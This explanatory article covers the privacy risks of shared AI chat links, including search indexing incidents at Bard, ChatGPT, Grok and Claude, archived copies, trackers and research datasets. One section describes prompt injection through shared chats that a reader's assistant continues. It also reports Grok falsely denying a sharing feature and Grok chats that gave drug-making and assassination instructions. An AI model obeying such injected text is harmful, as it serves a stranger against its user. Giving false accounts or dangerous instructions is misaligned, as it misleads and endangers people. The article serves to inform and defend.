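# Shared AI conversation links: privacy exposure and use in attacks

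## What a shared conversation link is

A shared link is a web address that lets other people open someone's chat with an AI assistant, or content from that chat. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the search assistant Perplexity all offer such links. *ShareChat* (2025) collected its dataset of real chatbot conversations from the pages these links open. People use the links to send a worked answer to a colleague, show friends something odd, or keep a reference for later. Before the share button existed, they mostly sent screenshots.

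Kaiser (2026) reports in *Duck.ai now lets you share chats, privately and on your terms* that shared chats from ChatGPT and Claude have appeared in search results, sometimes with users' names and other personal details. Anyone can write a chat and share it, so a shared chat may also contain text that a stranger wrote with bad intentions.

### From the share button to the reader's screen

Suppose Ana has asked ChatGPT ten questions about a lease dispute and wants her brother to read the last answer. She presses Share, looks over a preview and creates a link. OpenAI's servers copy the messages as they stand at that moment and store the copy as a page with its own address. The page and the chat are separate records, and the account data that users can export lists an ID for the shared link beside the ID for the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in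 ChatGPT*.

Ana pastes the address into a text message. Her brother taps it, his browser sends a request to OpenAI's server, and the server returns the page. The server doesn't check that he is the person Ana meant to share it with, so a stranger with the address would get the same page.

Her brother also sees the entire conversation up to the moment Ana shared it, not just the last answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* explains this with a similar example, a conversation of ten prompts. To send only one answer, Ana would have to use the share option underneath it.

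The copy is a snapshot, so later messages do not change it. If Ana then discusses her debts in the same chat, her brother will not see those messages unless she updates the link.

Companies differ in what they include in the snapshot. A ChatGPT link can include images and uploaded files. Google warns that images a user uploads to Gemini are visible on the shared page and that readers can download them. Anthropic leaves attached files out of a Claude snapshot, along with the raw data that Claude retrieves from outside services, but it includes artifacts, the documents and small apps that a user makes in Claude. According to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*, the snapshot still includes whatever Claude wrote about an attached file. If Claude quoted a medical letter in its reply, the snapshot omits the letter but keeps the quotation. It also keeps bank figures that Claude took from a user's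 linked accounts and repeated in an answer or a chart.

Businesses and universities can run ChatGPT as a managed workspace, and shared links from such a workspace open only for its members. These links may be live, meaning that they can include messages the author adds after sharing. OpenAI's pages conflict on this point. Its general article on shared links warns that later messages can appear, while *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* states that they are not added automatically. It is safer to assume that they can appear, because an author who mistakes a live link for a snapshot may type something private, such as a salary figure, into a page that colleagues are still reading, while the opposite mistake loses only a little convenience.

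### An address that works as a key

Web engineers call an address like Ana's a capability URL. It is hard to guess, and it grants access to anyone who has it. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, a finding of the World Wide Web Consortium's architecture group, contrasts it with the other broad way of controlling access, in which the server requires a password or a cookie before it shows the page. Common examples of capability URLs are the link in a password-reset email and the private address of a Google calendar. They spare people a login and let a recipient bring in a colleague without going back to the owner, which is useful for a meeting poll but a weakness for a chat about a lease dispute.

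Claude now offers both methods. By default, a user invites readers by email, and each reader must sign in with the invited address. If an invited reader forwards the email, nobody else can open the link, according to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*. On personal plans, the user can instead choose a public link, which is a capability URL.

An outsider gains almost nothing by guessing. Public links to Claude chats carry an identifier in the UUID format, a standard 128-bit label that usually appears as 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups. In version 4, the random kind, six bits mark the version and variant and the other 122 are random, as Davis, Peabody and Leach specify in *RFC 9562*, the internet standard for the format. That allows 2^122 identifiers, or about 5.3 × 10^36. Now assume that a billion links are live, a figure picked only to make the sum concrete. The chance that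 one random guess hits any of them is

10^9 ÷ (5.3 × 10^36) ≈ 1.9 × 10^−28,

or about 2 in 10^28. A machine that tried a million addresses a second, on a server that never slowed it down, would need on average some 170 trillion years to find its first chat. Had the service simply numbered its pages in order, anyone could have walked through them.

This calculation assumes good random numbers, and the two technical documents disagree about relying on UUIDs for them. Tennison recommends at least 120 random bits and judges a version 4 UUID sufficient. Davis and colleagues forbid the use of UUIDs as identifiers "whose mere possession grants access", because a flaw in the source of randomness would make them predictable. A service that uses a cryptographically secure generator, as their standard recommends, gets roughly the odds above. If the generator is faulty, the links could be much easier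 to guess, and nobody can detect the fault by looking at a single link. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* describes each address as a long random string that outsiders cannot guess, and nothing in the published accounts of exposed ChatGPT and Claude chats suggests that anyone guessed the links.

Links get out because people or software pass them on. The human routes are obvious enough: a recipient forwards the message, posts the link on a forum, or leaves the address bar in view during a presentation. The software routes are easier to miss. Tennison lists a good many of them:

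- Browsers keep addresses in their history, and some services synchronise that history across devices.
- Web servers write addresses into logs in plain text.
- A page that loads an image or script from another site may disclose its own address to that site.
- Some browsers send visited addresses to a central server to check for phishing.
- A stray space in a pasted address can turn it into a query to a search engine.

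None of these programs can recognise that a particular address is supposed to be a secret.

Email providers and corporate security gateways can also expose links, because they often forward suspicious ones to scanning services such as VirusTotal and URLScan.io, which may leave them visible in public reports. For *The Silent Spill* (2026), Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues collected 6,094,475 addresses from scanning services, web archives and sites for pasting text. Their software flagged 12,331 as potential exposures, including 26 live password-reset links and 12 contracts or other documents open for signature. They checked samples by hand and found that 10 to 15 percent of the flagged items in most categories were false alarms. The study covered tokens, invoices and documents in general, and some of its searches targeted domains where leaks were likely, so its ratio can't be used to estimate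 how often shared AI chats become public. But it shows that a link can become public even if its owner sent it to only one person and that person told nobody.

A leaked link is serious because services usually require nothing else for access. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of links that companies send by text message, traced the exposure of personal data at 172 of 177 services to links that anyone who had them could open.

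Duck.ai, the chat service of the search company DuckDuckGo, encrypts a shared chat on the author's device before uploading it. The key is in the part of the link after the # sign, which browsers typically do not send to servers, so DuckDuckGo stores a chat that it cannot read. This protects the author from the company and from a thief who copies the company's storage, but not from someone who has the whole link, since it includes the key. Kaiser, writing for DuckDuckGo, acknowledges that no technical measure can stop a reader from saving a chat or showing it to others.

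### Private, reachable, findable, published

Describing a page like Ana's takes more categories than "public" and "private." A chat is private when only its author, or people the author has named who must sign in, can open it. It is reachable by link when anyone with the address can open it but nothing leads strangers to the address. It is findable by search when a search engine has indexed the page and can show it in results. It is published when somebody has posted it for an audience, on a forum or in a feed.

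Gems, customised versions of Gemini that users can share, have nearly the same sharing levels. Google's *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps* says a Gem can be private, open to everyone in an organisation, open to anyone with the link, or public, which lets people find it through Google search. In 2025, Meta's AI app published shared conversations in a public feed, and some users seemed not to realise this, as Horne recalls in *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (2026).

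With most shared chats, the author picks the second level, but any recipient can publish the chat by posting the link. A search engine's crawler may then follow the link from the post. Horne reports that when shared Claude chats appeared in Google results in July 2026, Anthropic said links become discoverable only after users post them publicly. Services can ask search engines to leave share pages out, and most now do, but the request does not restrict who may open the page. OpenAI says its shared pages are not meant to be indexed, but that this does not make a link private. Anthropic advises users not to share anything through a public link that they would not post on the open web.

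### When the reader replies

If Ana's brother types a question under the shared conversation, ChatGPT copies the conversation into his history and continues it there, according to OpenAI. Ana does not see his question, and his additions do not change her chat or the page she shared. His copy remains even if she later deletes the link. Services differ on whether they let people continue a shared conversation.

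| Kind of link | Who can open it | Messages the author adds later | What a reader's reply does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Anyone with the link | Stay out until the author updates the link | Starts a private copy in the reader's account |
| ChatGPT, managed workspace | Members of the workspace | May appear; OpenAI's pages conflict | Starts a new private conversation |
| Claude, public link | Anyone with the link | Stay out until the author updates the snapshot | Readers cannot reply |
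| Claude, email invitation | The invited person, signed in | Stay out until the author updates the snapshot | Readers cannot reply |
| Gemini, public link | Anyone with the link | Stay out | Continues the chat in the reader's Gemini, except for chats with Gems |
| Duck.ai | Anyone with the full link | Stay out | Continues the chat privately |

Until the reader replies, he is only looking at a web page. Once he replies, the whole text becomes the start of a conversation between him and his own assistant, and the model uses it to answer him. This is harmless and useful when Ana is the author, but if the author is a stranger, that stranger has supplied part of what the assistant reads.

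That allows prompt injection, in which someone places text in what a model reads so that the model follows that person instead of the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example. A user asks an assistant to research apartments that meet certain criteria, and one landlord's listing contains an instruction to choose it whatever the user prefers. If the assistant obeys, the user gets a poor recommendation and may never learn why. The attack can work because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one body of text. Current models enforce no security boundary between the two, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Developers train models to ignore such instructions and add automated monitors to catch them, but OpenAI still called the problem unsolved in November 2025.

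### Danger to the author, danger to the reader

A shared link can therefore do harm in two ways. First, the page may reveal something about its author, as when Ana's landlord comes across her account of the lease dispute. This can happen even if nobody wrote anything false or malicious. The harm depends on how far the link spread and who kept a copy.

A shared page can also harm its reader. An attacker may prepare the chat in advance, either to deceive the person who reads it or to steer the assistant that continues it. The attacker wants the page to spread, so it helps them if search engines list it. The reader has to work out who wrote the text and why, and the long random address doesn't help with that because the attacker is the one who sends the link.

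## Checking who can find a shared conversation

Ana's brother knows little about leases, so he posts her link in a tenants' forum and asks for opinions. A search engine may now list her chat because a public page links to it.

### How a search engine comes to list a page

Google search works in three stages, called crawling, indexing and serving. Google's crawler, Googlebot, is a program that visits web pages automatically. It reads the forum, collects the addresses it finds there, and fetches Ana's page as a browser would. Google then analyses the text and stores it in its database. When somebody searches for matching words, perhaps the name of Ana's landlord, Google shows the page among the results.

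Google doesn't promise to take any page through all three stages, so someone who posts a link can't tell in advance whether it will turn up in search results.

Crawlers can find shared conversations through the AI company's own website. If the company includes share pages in its sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for search engines, or links to them from elsewhere on its site, they are all easy to discover, including those that users sent to one friend. Otherwise, crawlers have to find each link somewhere else, such as in a forum post.

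### Do not fetch, do not list

People often confuse robots.txt with noindex. A website uses a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which of its addresses they should not fetch, and a noindex rule to tell search engines not to list a page. The site attaches the noindex rule to the page itself, either as a tag in the page's code or in the header, a short block of technical information that the server sends with the page.

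Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* warns that the file is not a way to keep a page out of Google's results. If OpenAI used robots.txt to block Googlebot from share pages, Googlebot would still find the link to Ana's chat on the tenants' forum, and Google could list it without opening the page. The result would have no description, but it could include the words her brother used for the link, such as "my sister's fight with her landlord". Anyone who clicked the result could read the whole chat.

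Google's *Unblock a page blocked by robots.txt* says this outcome is unlikely for any given page. But a service may have many share pages, so some of them can still appear in the results even if the chance for each is small.

Noindex is stronger than robots.txt. Once Googlebot has read the noindex rule, Google drops the page from its results entirely, however many sites link to it. But Googlebot must fetch the page to read the rule. If a site applies both instructions to the same page, robots.txt prevents Googlebot from fetching the page and reading the noindex rule.

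| What the site does | Can Googlebot read the page? | What Google may list if other sites link to the page |
|---|---|---|
| Gives neither instruction | Yes | The page, with a description |
| Blocks the page in robots.txt | No | The address and the link's wording, without a description |
| Adds noindex | Yes | Nothing, once Googlebot has read the rule |
| Does both | No | The address and the link's wording, without a description |
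| Requires a password | No | Nothing |

Noindex also takes time to remove a page that Google has already listed. Googlebot has to crawl the page again to find the new rule, which may take months for a page of little importance, according to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*. The site's owner can ask Google to recrawl the page sooner or remove it quickly.

Both instructions work only if the crawler follows them. Google cautions that other search engines may interpret noindex differently and that some crawlers ignore robots.txt. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* describes a similar limit for the company's own search crawler. If a site has blocked that crawler but OpenAI learns a page's address from elsewhere, its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, may still show the link and title.

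Ana can check some of this herself. Anyone can read a site's robots.txt file, and a browser's developer tools display the header that came with a page. She would learn which rules apply today, but not which applied when a crawler last visited. Only verified owners of a site can use Google's tool for inspecting how Googlebot saw a page, so she depends on OpenAI for that. If she searches for her own chat and finds nothing, the page may be missing from that search engine's index or may rank too low for her to notice. Another search engine may have it.

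### Bard, 2023

In an early case from September 2023, search consultant Gagan Ghotra noticed that Google Search was listing shared conversations from Bard, Google's chatbot, which was later renamed Gemini. Ghotra posted a screenshot of several results, and VentureBeat reported the exchange that followed. Peter Liu, a research scientist at Google, replied that this affected only conversations that users had chosen to share. Ghotra answered that most users would expect only people with the link to be able to see a shared chat.

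Bard's share option supported Ghotra's reading, since it let "anyone with the link" see the selected text. Google agreed, saying it had not intended search engines to list shared chats and was working to stop them from doing so.

Google's crawlers picked up some shared Bard chats because the share pages did not set noindex correctly, according to Willison (2023) in *Google was accidentally leaking its Bard AI chats into public search results*. Google could not remove the results immediately. Search Engine Journal's *Google Working To Remove Bard Chat Transcripts From Search* quotes Google's search liaison, who explained that removing Google's own addresses can be more complicated than removing those of other sites.

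### ChatGPT, 2025

OpenAI, by contrast, deliberately let search engines list shared chats, though only if the user agreed. On April 26, 2025, its help page still said that shared links "are not indexed by search engines". By April 28, the page said that links would not appear in search results by default, but that a user could "manually enable the link to be indexed by search engines". Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* (2025) shows archived copies of both versions side by side.

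The copies date the change in the help text to within two days, but the option itself may have reached users a little earlier or later. OpenAI did not formally announce the option, according to CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Blocks ChatGPT Conversations From Indexing by Search Engines*, so someone who had checked the help page in early April had no particular reason to check again.

The option was a checkbox in the window that appeared after a user created a link. It was unchecked by default and labeled "Make this chat discoverable". A second line read "Allows it to be shown in web searches". The button for copying the link was just below.

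At the end of July, the magazine Fast Company searched Google for ChatGPT's share pages and got nearly 4,500 results. Some of the chats described addiction, physical abuse or serious mental illness. ChatGPT did not show users' names, but a few people had given enough detail to identify themselves. Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* acknowledges that many of the other chats contained nothing personal.

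OpenAI at first defended the option's label as "sufficiently clear", according to Morris's *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (2025). On July 31 it dropped the option. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, called it a short-lived experiment to help people find useful conversations and said it had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things". OpenAI also promised to work on removing the listed chats from search engines, according to the full statement reprinted in Goodwin's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears*. The search-marketing agency Growtika reports that OpenAI added noindex to the pages and that Google removed them at OpenAI's request. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search* noted that cached copies could keep some chats in search results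 for a while.

OpenAI removed only the box and kept the share button, although some later news reports give the impression that it removed sharing altogether. OpenAI's current FAQ on shared links has no entry about search results.

Nobody has published a figure for how many of the 4,500 authors misunderstood the box, and a listed chat looks the same whether its author ticked the box deliberately or by accident. The software developer Simon Willison disagreed with commentators who couldn't see how anyone had misread such plain wording. In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, Willison (2025) argues that to understand the box, a person must know how a capability URL works, that search engines keep indexes, and that a website can choose whether its pages go into them. He adds that "discoverable" is jargon and that people in a hurry tick boxes without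 reading. Few people who want to share a chat also want it on Google, so a careful reader might even conclude that the box must mean something else. Willison did not test this argument on users, but the content of the chats makes it plausible, since it's hard to imagine many people deliberately putting an account of their own trauma into search results.

Clearer wording might not have been enough. In Meta's AI app, the label on the button for posting to the public feed said that anyone could see the post. Willison thought the label was excellent, but people still seem to have posted there by accident. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because he saw the label in August 2025, two months after the embarrassing posts made news, and he acknowledged that Meta might have reworded it in between. Google also indexed posts from that feed.

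### Grok, 2025

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, used OpenAI's trouble to promote his own chatbot. When a post generated by Grok denied that it had any such sharing feature, Musk replied "Grok ftw" ("for the win"). The post was wrong, and users had been warning since at least January that Google was listing Grok chats, according to PC Gamer's *Despite Grok's claims to the contrary, over 370,000 xAI conversations*. The magazine also saw shared chats from August 10, nine days after the denial.

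Later that month Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. When a user pressed Grok's share button, xAI created a page for the chat, published the link on Grok's website and left the page open to search engines, according to Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*. The share function had no box to tick and no disclaimer. If xAI's own site linked to the pages, crawlers could find them even when the user had sent the link to only one person, who had told nobody.

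Many of the chats were ordinary, such as requests for meal plans, questions about medical conditions, and drafts of social media posts. At least one contained a password. In others, Grok gave instructions for making illegal drugs, and one described how to assassinate Musk.

Even an AI researcher, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, was surprised to find that Google listed Grok chats he had shared with his team. He told Forbes this happened "despite no warnings of it". eWeek's *Grok AI’s Share Feature Exposed Thousands of User Chats on Google* (2025) relays his remark and one from Andrew Clifford, a British journalist who had used Grok to draft tweets and was only mildly annoyed. xAI did not immediately respond when Nolan asked for comment.

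Some people wanted their chats to appear in search results. Forbes found marketers discussing how to write Grok conversations that mentioned their products so that Google would list those conversations. The total may therefore include pages shared for publicity, so it does not measure how many people the listing harmed.

### Claude, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Forbes found shared Claude conversations on Google and Bing. It counted roughly 600, according to Tech2. Anthropic spokesperson Gabby Curtis told Forbes that the chats were visible only because users had posted the links online or on social media. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* reports that she also said Anthropic gave search engines no directory or sitemap of shared chats and blocked them from crawling its site. The results later disappeared.

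Her explanation is consistent with how Google describes its system, since Google can list an address it finds on another site even when it is blocked from crawling the page. But Forbes traced one user whose Claude material was in the results and who denied sharing it online, according to Futurism (2026). The denial doesn't refute Anthropic's explanation, because a recipient may have posted the link, or one of the programs that pass addresses on may have exposed it. However, it makes it harder to believe that every author personally posted their link publicly.

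The problem returned on the weekend of July 25 and 26, 2026, when Reddit users found that a simple search brought up a long list of shared Claude chats. Some contained résumés with names and contact details, and some apparently came from people's work. The news site TechCrunch found files with the names and phone numbers of primary school children. According to a BBC report carried by Hiru News, users who shared a Claude chat were told that "anyone with the link" could view it, with no mention of search engines. Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo also listed chats (TechSpot, 2026).

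Anthropic gave much the same answer as in 2025. Google replied that website owners decide whether search engines may list their pages. It also told Horne that users might have posted the addresses on forums or social media, so the companies agreed on at least one way the links could have become public.

The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines*, drawing on the Reddit discussion, reports that the share pages apparently lacked a noindex tag. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* describes a direct check on July 27, which found that the server did send a noindex instruction with a share page. However, Claude's robots.txt disallowed crawling of share pages, so Googlebot had no permission to read the instruction. The article notes that Daniel Glover, an independent IT consultant, had reported the same conflict a day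 earlier.

Anthropic's explanation is consistent with the faulty settings. Anthropic explained how search engines learned the addresses, and the settings are why Google could list an address once it had learned it. The rules that Search Engine Journal found blocked Googlebot from fetching the share pages, so Google had to find the links somewhere else. A noindex that Googlebot could read would have kept the pages out of Google's results even if users had posted the links widely.

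The Decoder may still have been right about the period before the weekend. Search Engine Journal could not establish what the server had sent when Google first found the pages, and Anthropic may have added the noindex only after the story broke. Google gives no description for a page it is not allowed to fetch, so any of the original results that quoted a line from a chat would suggest that Googlebot had been able to read the page at some point.

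By Monday, July 27, the search that Reddit users had shared no longer returned the chats on Google. But many of the links still opened for anyone who already had them, Nolan (2026) reported in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*. Chats stayed visible for longer on Bing and Brave.

Such a fast disappearance suggests that Anthropic asked Google to remove the pages. The crawl rules alone would not explain it, because a robots.txt block does not remove pages that Google has already listed, and it also kept Googlebot from reading the noindex rule. The BBC also concluded that Anthropic had probably used Google's tools for website owners.

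Artifacts stayed in Google's search results longer than chats. On Monday afternoon, Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) could no longer find chats on Google but still found artifacts, including business plans and documents on how to run a clinical trial. Claude publishes artifacts under a different address path from chats, and its robots.txt did not mention the artifact path. Search Engine Journal did not check whether the artifact pages had their own noindex directive.

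The July 2026 case appears to be the latest in which a search engine listed shared chats in bulk. Advertising and tracking companies can also gain access to chats. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, September 2026) examined the websites and mobile apps of nine AI services for advertising and tracking software. Several providers sent titles, prompts or screenshots from conversations to other companies, often with an identifier that could link them to a particular user. Some also had no access check on the permanent addresses of conversations, so a tracker that received an address could read the whole conversation. Neither robots.txt nor noindex prevents this, because the provider's own page or app sends the data.

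### Three routes into the results

The companies in these episodes handled share links differently. Nolan (2026) attributes the episodes to services publishing share links automatically and leaving them open to search engines. That description fits Grok, but ChatGPT users had to tick a box first, and Anthropic denies giving search engines any list of links.

For a careful user whose link went to one friend and no further, the risk differed by service. On Grok in August 2025, the chat could have ended up on Google without any on-screen warning. On ChatGPT that same summer, the chat should have stayed off Google unless the user had ticked the box, so the danger was that the user would misunderstand the choice. On Claude, if Anthropic's account is complete, the chat would have stayed off Google because no crawler would have found the address. The danger there came later, often from someone other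 than the author, such as a recipient who posted the link in a forum, as Ana's brother did.

Removing the box dealt with accidental ticks at OpenAI, but it would have done nothing at Anthropic, which had no such box. A warning in the share window would have helped Grok's users decide whether to press the button. It would do less for Ana, who can't control where her brother posts the link even if she reads the whole warning. A noindex instruction that crawlers can read works in all of these situations, at least with search engines that respect it, because it takes effect after the crawler has found the page. Bard's pages failed at this step, and on July 27, 2026, Claude's pages had the instruction but Googlebot was blocked from reading it.

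In their statements, companies tend to blend the question of whether a user chose to share a chat with the question of who is responsible when it appears in search results. Even if the user chose to share it, the service may have been able to keep the page out of search.

### What the counts measure

The published totals range from a couple of hundred to more than 370,000, but they can't be used to rank how badly each company did.

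| Chats | Published figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2025 | Nearly 4,500 | Fast Company's search on Google |
| Grok, August 2025 | More than 370,000 | Forbes's count on Google |
| Grok, August 2025 | Nearly 300,000 | The BBC's search on Google |
| Claude, September 2025 | Roughly 600 | Forbes, as Tech2 reports it; Google and Bing |
| Claude, July 2026 | More than 200 | Reddit users' finds, as the BBC reports them; at least 25 pages of results |
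| Claude, July 2026 | Several hundred, or thousands | News reports based on Reddit |

The number of results a search engine displays is an estimate, because counting every matching page for each search would be slow. The estimate can change from one day or one query to the next. A search limited to one website may also leave out pages that the search engine has indexed from that site. Fast Company warned that its own figure was probably too low because Google may not index every conversation.

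The two figures for Grok show roughly how uncertain these counts are. Forbes counted more than 370,000 conversations. The BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* reported nearly 300,000 from its own search in the same month, about a fifth fewer. Google may have dropped some pages between the two counts, the newsrooms may have searched differently, or the estimated number of results may have changed.

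Counts of the Claude chats that could be found through search in July 2026 differed partly because people were counting different things. At about ten Google results per page, 25 pages would hold about 250 chats, which agrees with the BBC's "more than 200". That is roughly the number people could page through, and search engines often stop showing results long before they run out of matches. *Oups, vos discussions partagées sur Claude ont été indexées par Google* (Belfiore, 2026) gives several hundred and adds that some forum users put the number in the thousands. The Decoder also reports thousands. The lower figure is better supported, but only as a minimum.

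Even exact counts would not allow a fair comparison between companies. Grok's total was about 80 times ChatGPT's. Some of that gap probably reflects the design, since pressing the share button was enough to make a Grok chat eligible for search, while a ChatGPT user also had to tick a box. But the gap also depends on how many chats people shared on each service and how long search engines could list them. A company with few listed chats may have protected its users well, or few of its users may have shared anything. Telling these apart would require the number of share links at each service on the day of the count.

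Nolan writes in a 2026 article that almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations were exposed on Google, more than 20 times the number Fast Company found there. That figure may instead describe copies saved by the Internet Archive, which Growtika reports had stored more than 100,000 shared ChatGPT chats before OpenAI changed its pages. Removing a page from Google's results does not delete an archived copy.

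## Tracing copies and what they reveal

Suppose Ana regrets sharing her chat and deletes the link a week after her brother posted it. The address stops working, and Google eventually drops the result. But the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, may have already saved a copy of the page. Its Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages on its own servers, so Ana's deletion doesn't affect them.

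An archive can expose a chat's address as well as its text. The Wayback Machine keeps an index of the pages it has saved, so a stranger can collect thousands of long, random chat addresses without guessing any. Deleting a shared link stops people who have only the address from opening the chat, but it doesn't remove saved copies of the text.

### Chats at the Internet Archive

In August 2025 a researcher found more than 130,000 conversations from several assistants on the Internet Archive, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*. A blog post from that month, julian-b.xyz's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025), may describe the same search, though it gives a total of 143,142. The blogger took the Archive's lists of saved addresses for six assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Grok, Mistral and Qwen) and requested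 each chat from the company that ran the assistant. Because the companies were still serving the pages, a chat could be easy to collect even if Google didn't list it. Google had just stopped listing ChatGPT's links and had never listed those of several other assistants.

The author searched the chats for credentials and found access key IDs for Amazon's cloud service and a token for Replicate, a service that runs AI models. The token is the more serious exposure because a token can be enough to gain access on its own, while an access key ID works like a username and gives no access without the matching secret key. The author does not mention testing any of these credentials, but notes that every Claude page in the collection showed the full name of the person who had shared it.

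Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), written with the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur, counted 110,000 ChatGPT conversations saved in full in the Archive. Most were harmless. In one, a user who claimed to be a lawyer for an energy group asked how to pay an indigenous Amazonian community as little as possible for its land. In another, a user had ChatGPT write most of an academic paper, then reported that the professor had already graded it. Nobody has confirmed that the first user was a lawyer, and people do invent such roles to test a chatbot.

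Many of these copies were older than OpenAI's "discoverable" checkbox, so users misreading the checkbox cannot explain them. According to an editors' note in the AI Incident Database (2025), the Archive had saved many of them by June 2024, about ten months before OpenAI's help page mentioned the option.

Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Digital Digging that OpenAI had not asked the Archive to exclude its share pages and that the Archive "would probably honor that request". On August 11 more than 100,000 of the chats were still accessible, according to The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025). They disappeared before mid-December. In *Edition 5* of a newsletter, the cybersecurity reporter Hakan describes listing 101,464 saved pages and copying more than 10,000 of them over three days. A few days later the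 Archive refused every request, and Hakan concluded that it had removed the chats. Given Graham's remark, the most likely reason is a request from OpenAI.

By then, other people had copies. Hakan kept the downloaded pages and mentions that the Washington Post had recently published an analysis of 47,000 shared ChatGPT chats.

The archived ChatGPT pages contained IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, and at first these looked like the chat authors' own. Hakan (2025) reports in *Edition 6* that a colleague shared a test chat and opened it over two different connections, and the address on the page changed with the connection. The addresses in the archived pages therefore seem to belong to the Archive's machines, so an archived page probably does not reveal where the chat's author was unless the author stated it in the chat.

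### The set of nearly 100,000

Another researcher, or perhaps one of the same people, gave 404 Media nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and Google had then indexed, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. The reporters found what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts, questions about relationships, and many requests for LinkedIn posts. One of the agreements was for an OpenAI employee, according to CPO Magazine.

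This is probably the source of the figure that Nolan repeated in 2026. The figure is close to the number of ChatGPT pages on Hakan's list, and collecting 100,000 chats through Google alone would have taken a great many searches, so the researcher may have started from the Archive's addresses too. The two collections could consist largely of the same chats, in which case adding their totals would count many chats twice.

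Gülen (2025) notes in *100,000 ChatGPT chats leaked via Google Search* that the researcher stayed anonymous. There is no public account of what happened to the collection afterwards. OpenAI's work with search engines could not have affected it.

### Addresses in other companies' logs

Some copies are with companies that neither Ana nor her brother has dealt with. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested 20 chatbots and found that 15 sent the page's address to at least one outside company, through ordinary analytics or advertising code. The addresses went to 29 destinations in all. Three of the chatbots (Genspark, SeaArt and Chaton) also sent the text of conversations to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what appears on a visitor's screen so the site's owner can replay it.

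A company that receives the address of a public share page can open the chat, as with the unprotected addresses Oliveira and colleagues found.

### Collections built for research

Researchers have gathered shared chats since 2023, when the main source was ShareGPT, a site where people posted ChatGPT conversations. One collection from that site contains 94,145 conversations. Newer collections use AI assistants' own share links.

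*ShareChat*, a paper by five researchers at Indiana University, collects 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, covering April 2023 to October 2025. People post shared conversation links on X, Reddit and Discord, but monitoring all those sites was impractical, so the researchers took addresses from the Wayback Machine and opened each page with an automated browser. Software then removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, and a language model checked the result. A university ethics board approved the collection, but the researchers did not ask permission from the people who wrote the chats.

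Such collections are still in use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question an assistant's answers, used a version downloaded in August 2026 that contained 129,584 conversations after filtering by language. A public website, *chatviz*, lets visitors search and explore the same material.

*sharetrawl* (2026) is larger, with 244,484 conversations from nine assistants as of September 2026, and its maintainers add more every week. They search web archives, code repositories, forums, social media and the public records of link-scanning services. Email filters pass links to those services, so a chat can enter the dataset even if nobody posted its link.

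The maintainers screen out child-abuse material but leave personal information in the text. They approve access requests by hand, and recipients must promise not to identify people or pass the data on.

They also keep each chat's original address, and 75,226 of these addresses came from *ShareChat*'s list. This weakens *ShareChat*'s redaction, because anyone with the address can open the original page while the link still works and read whatever the software removed.

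Mollaeefar and colleagues, whose findings come next, collected similar material and decided not to release any of it.

| Collection | Chats | Period | Personal details | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ShareChat* | 142,808 from five assistants | April 2023 to October 2025 | Software removed names, numbers and similar details | Public, for non-commercial research |
| *sharetrawl* | 244,484 from nine assistants | 2022 to September 2026 | Remain in the text | On approval, for non-commercial research |
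| Mollaeefar and colleagues | 102,627 from three assistants | Collected August 2025 | Software replaced those it recognised with codes before analysis | None; the team plans to delete the chats |

### What shared chats contain

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The researchers collected share links for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot from search engines and web archives, and were able to analyse 100,342 conversations. They discarded the assistants' replies, then used pattern-matching software to replace fixed-format items, such as email addresses and card numbers, with coded placeholders. A language model running on the team's own machine then searched the remaining text for 44 kinds of private detail and rated how serious each disclosure was.

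It flagged 8,131 conversations, or 8.1 percent, with 9,623 separate disclosures between them. The larger categories were:

- location, 3,485
- profile details such as names, jobs and family, 2,217
- identity numbers and account names, 1,030
- contact details, 829
- financial details, 447
- health, 327
- passwords, keys and other credentials, 250

The model rated about three quarters of the disclosures as low risk, such as a general area mentioned on its own. It rated 1,984 as high risk and 247 as critical, the level for disclosures like a working password or a health record tied to a named person. Credentials appeared in only about one in every 400 chats, but a thief with automated tools can search the whole collection as easily as the researchers did.

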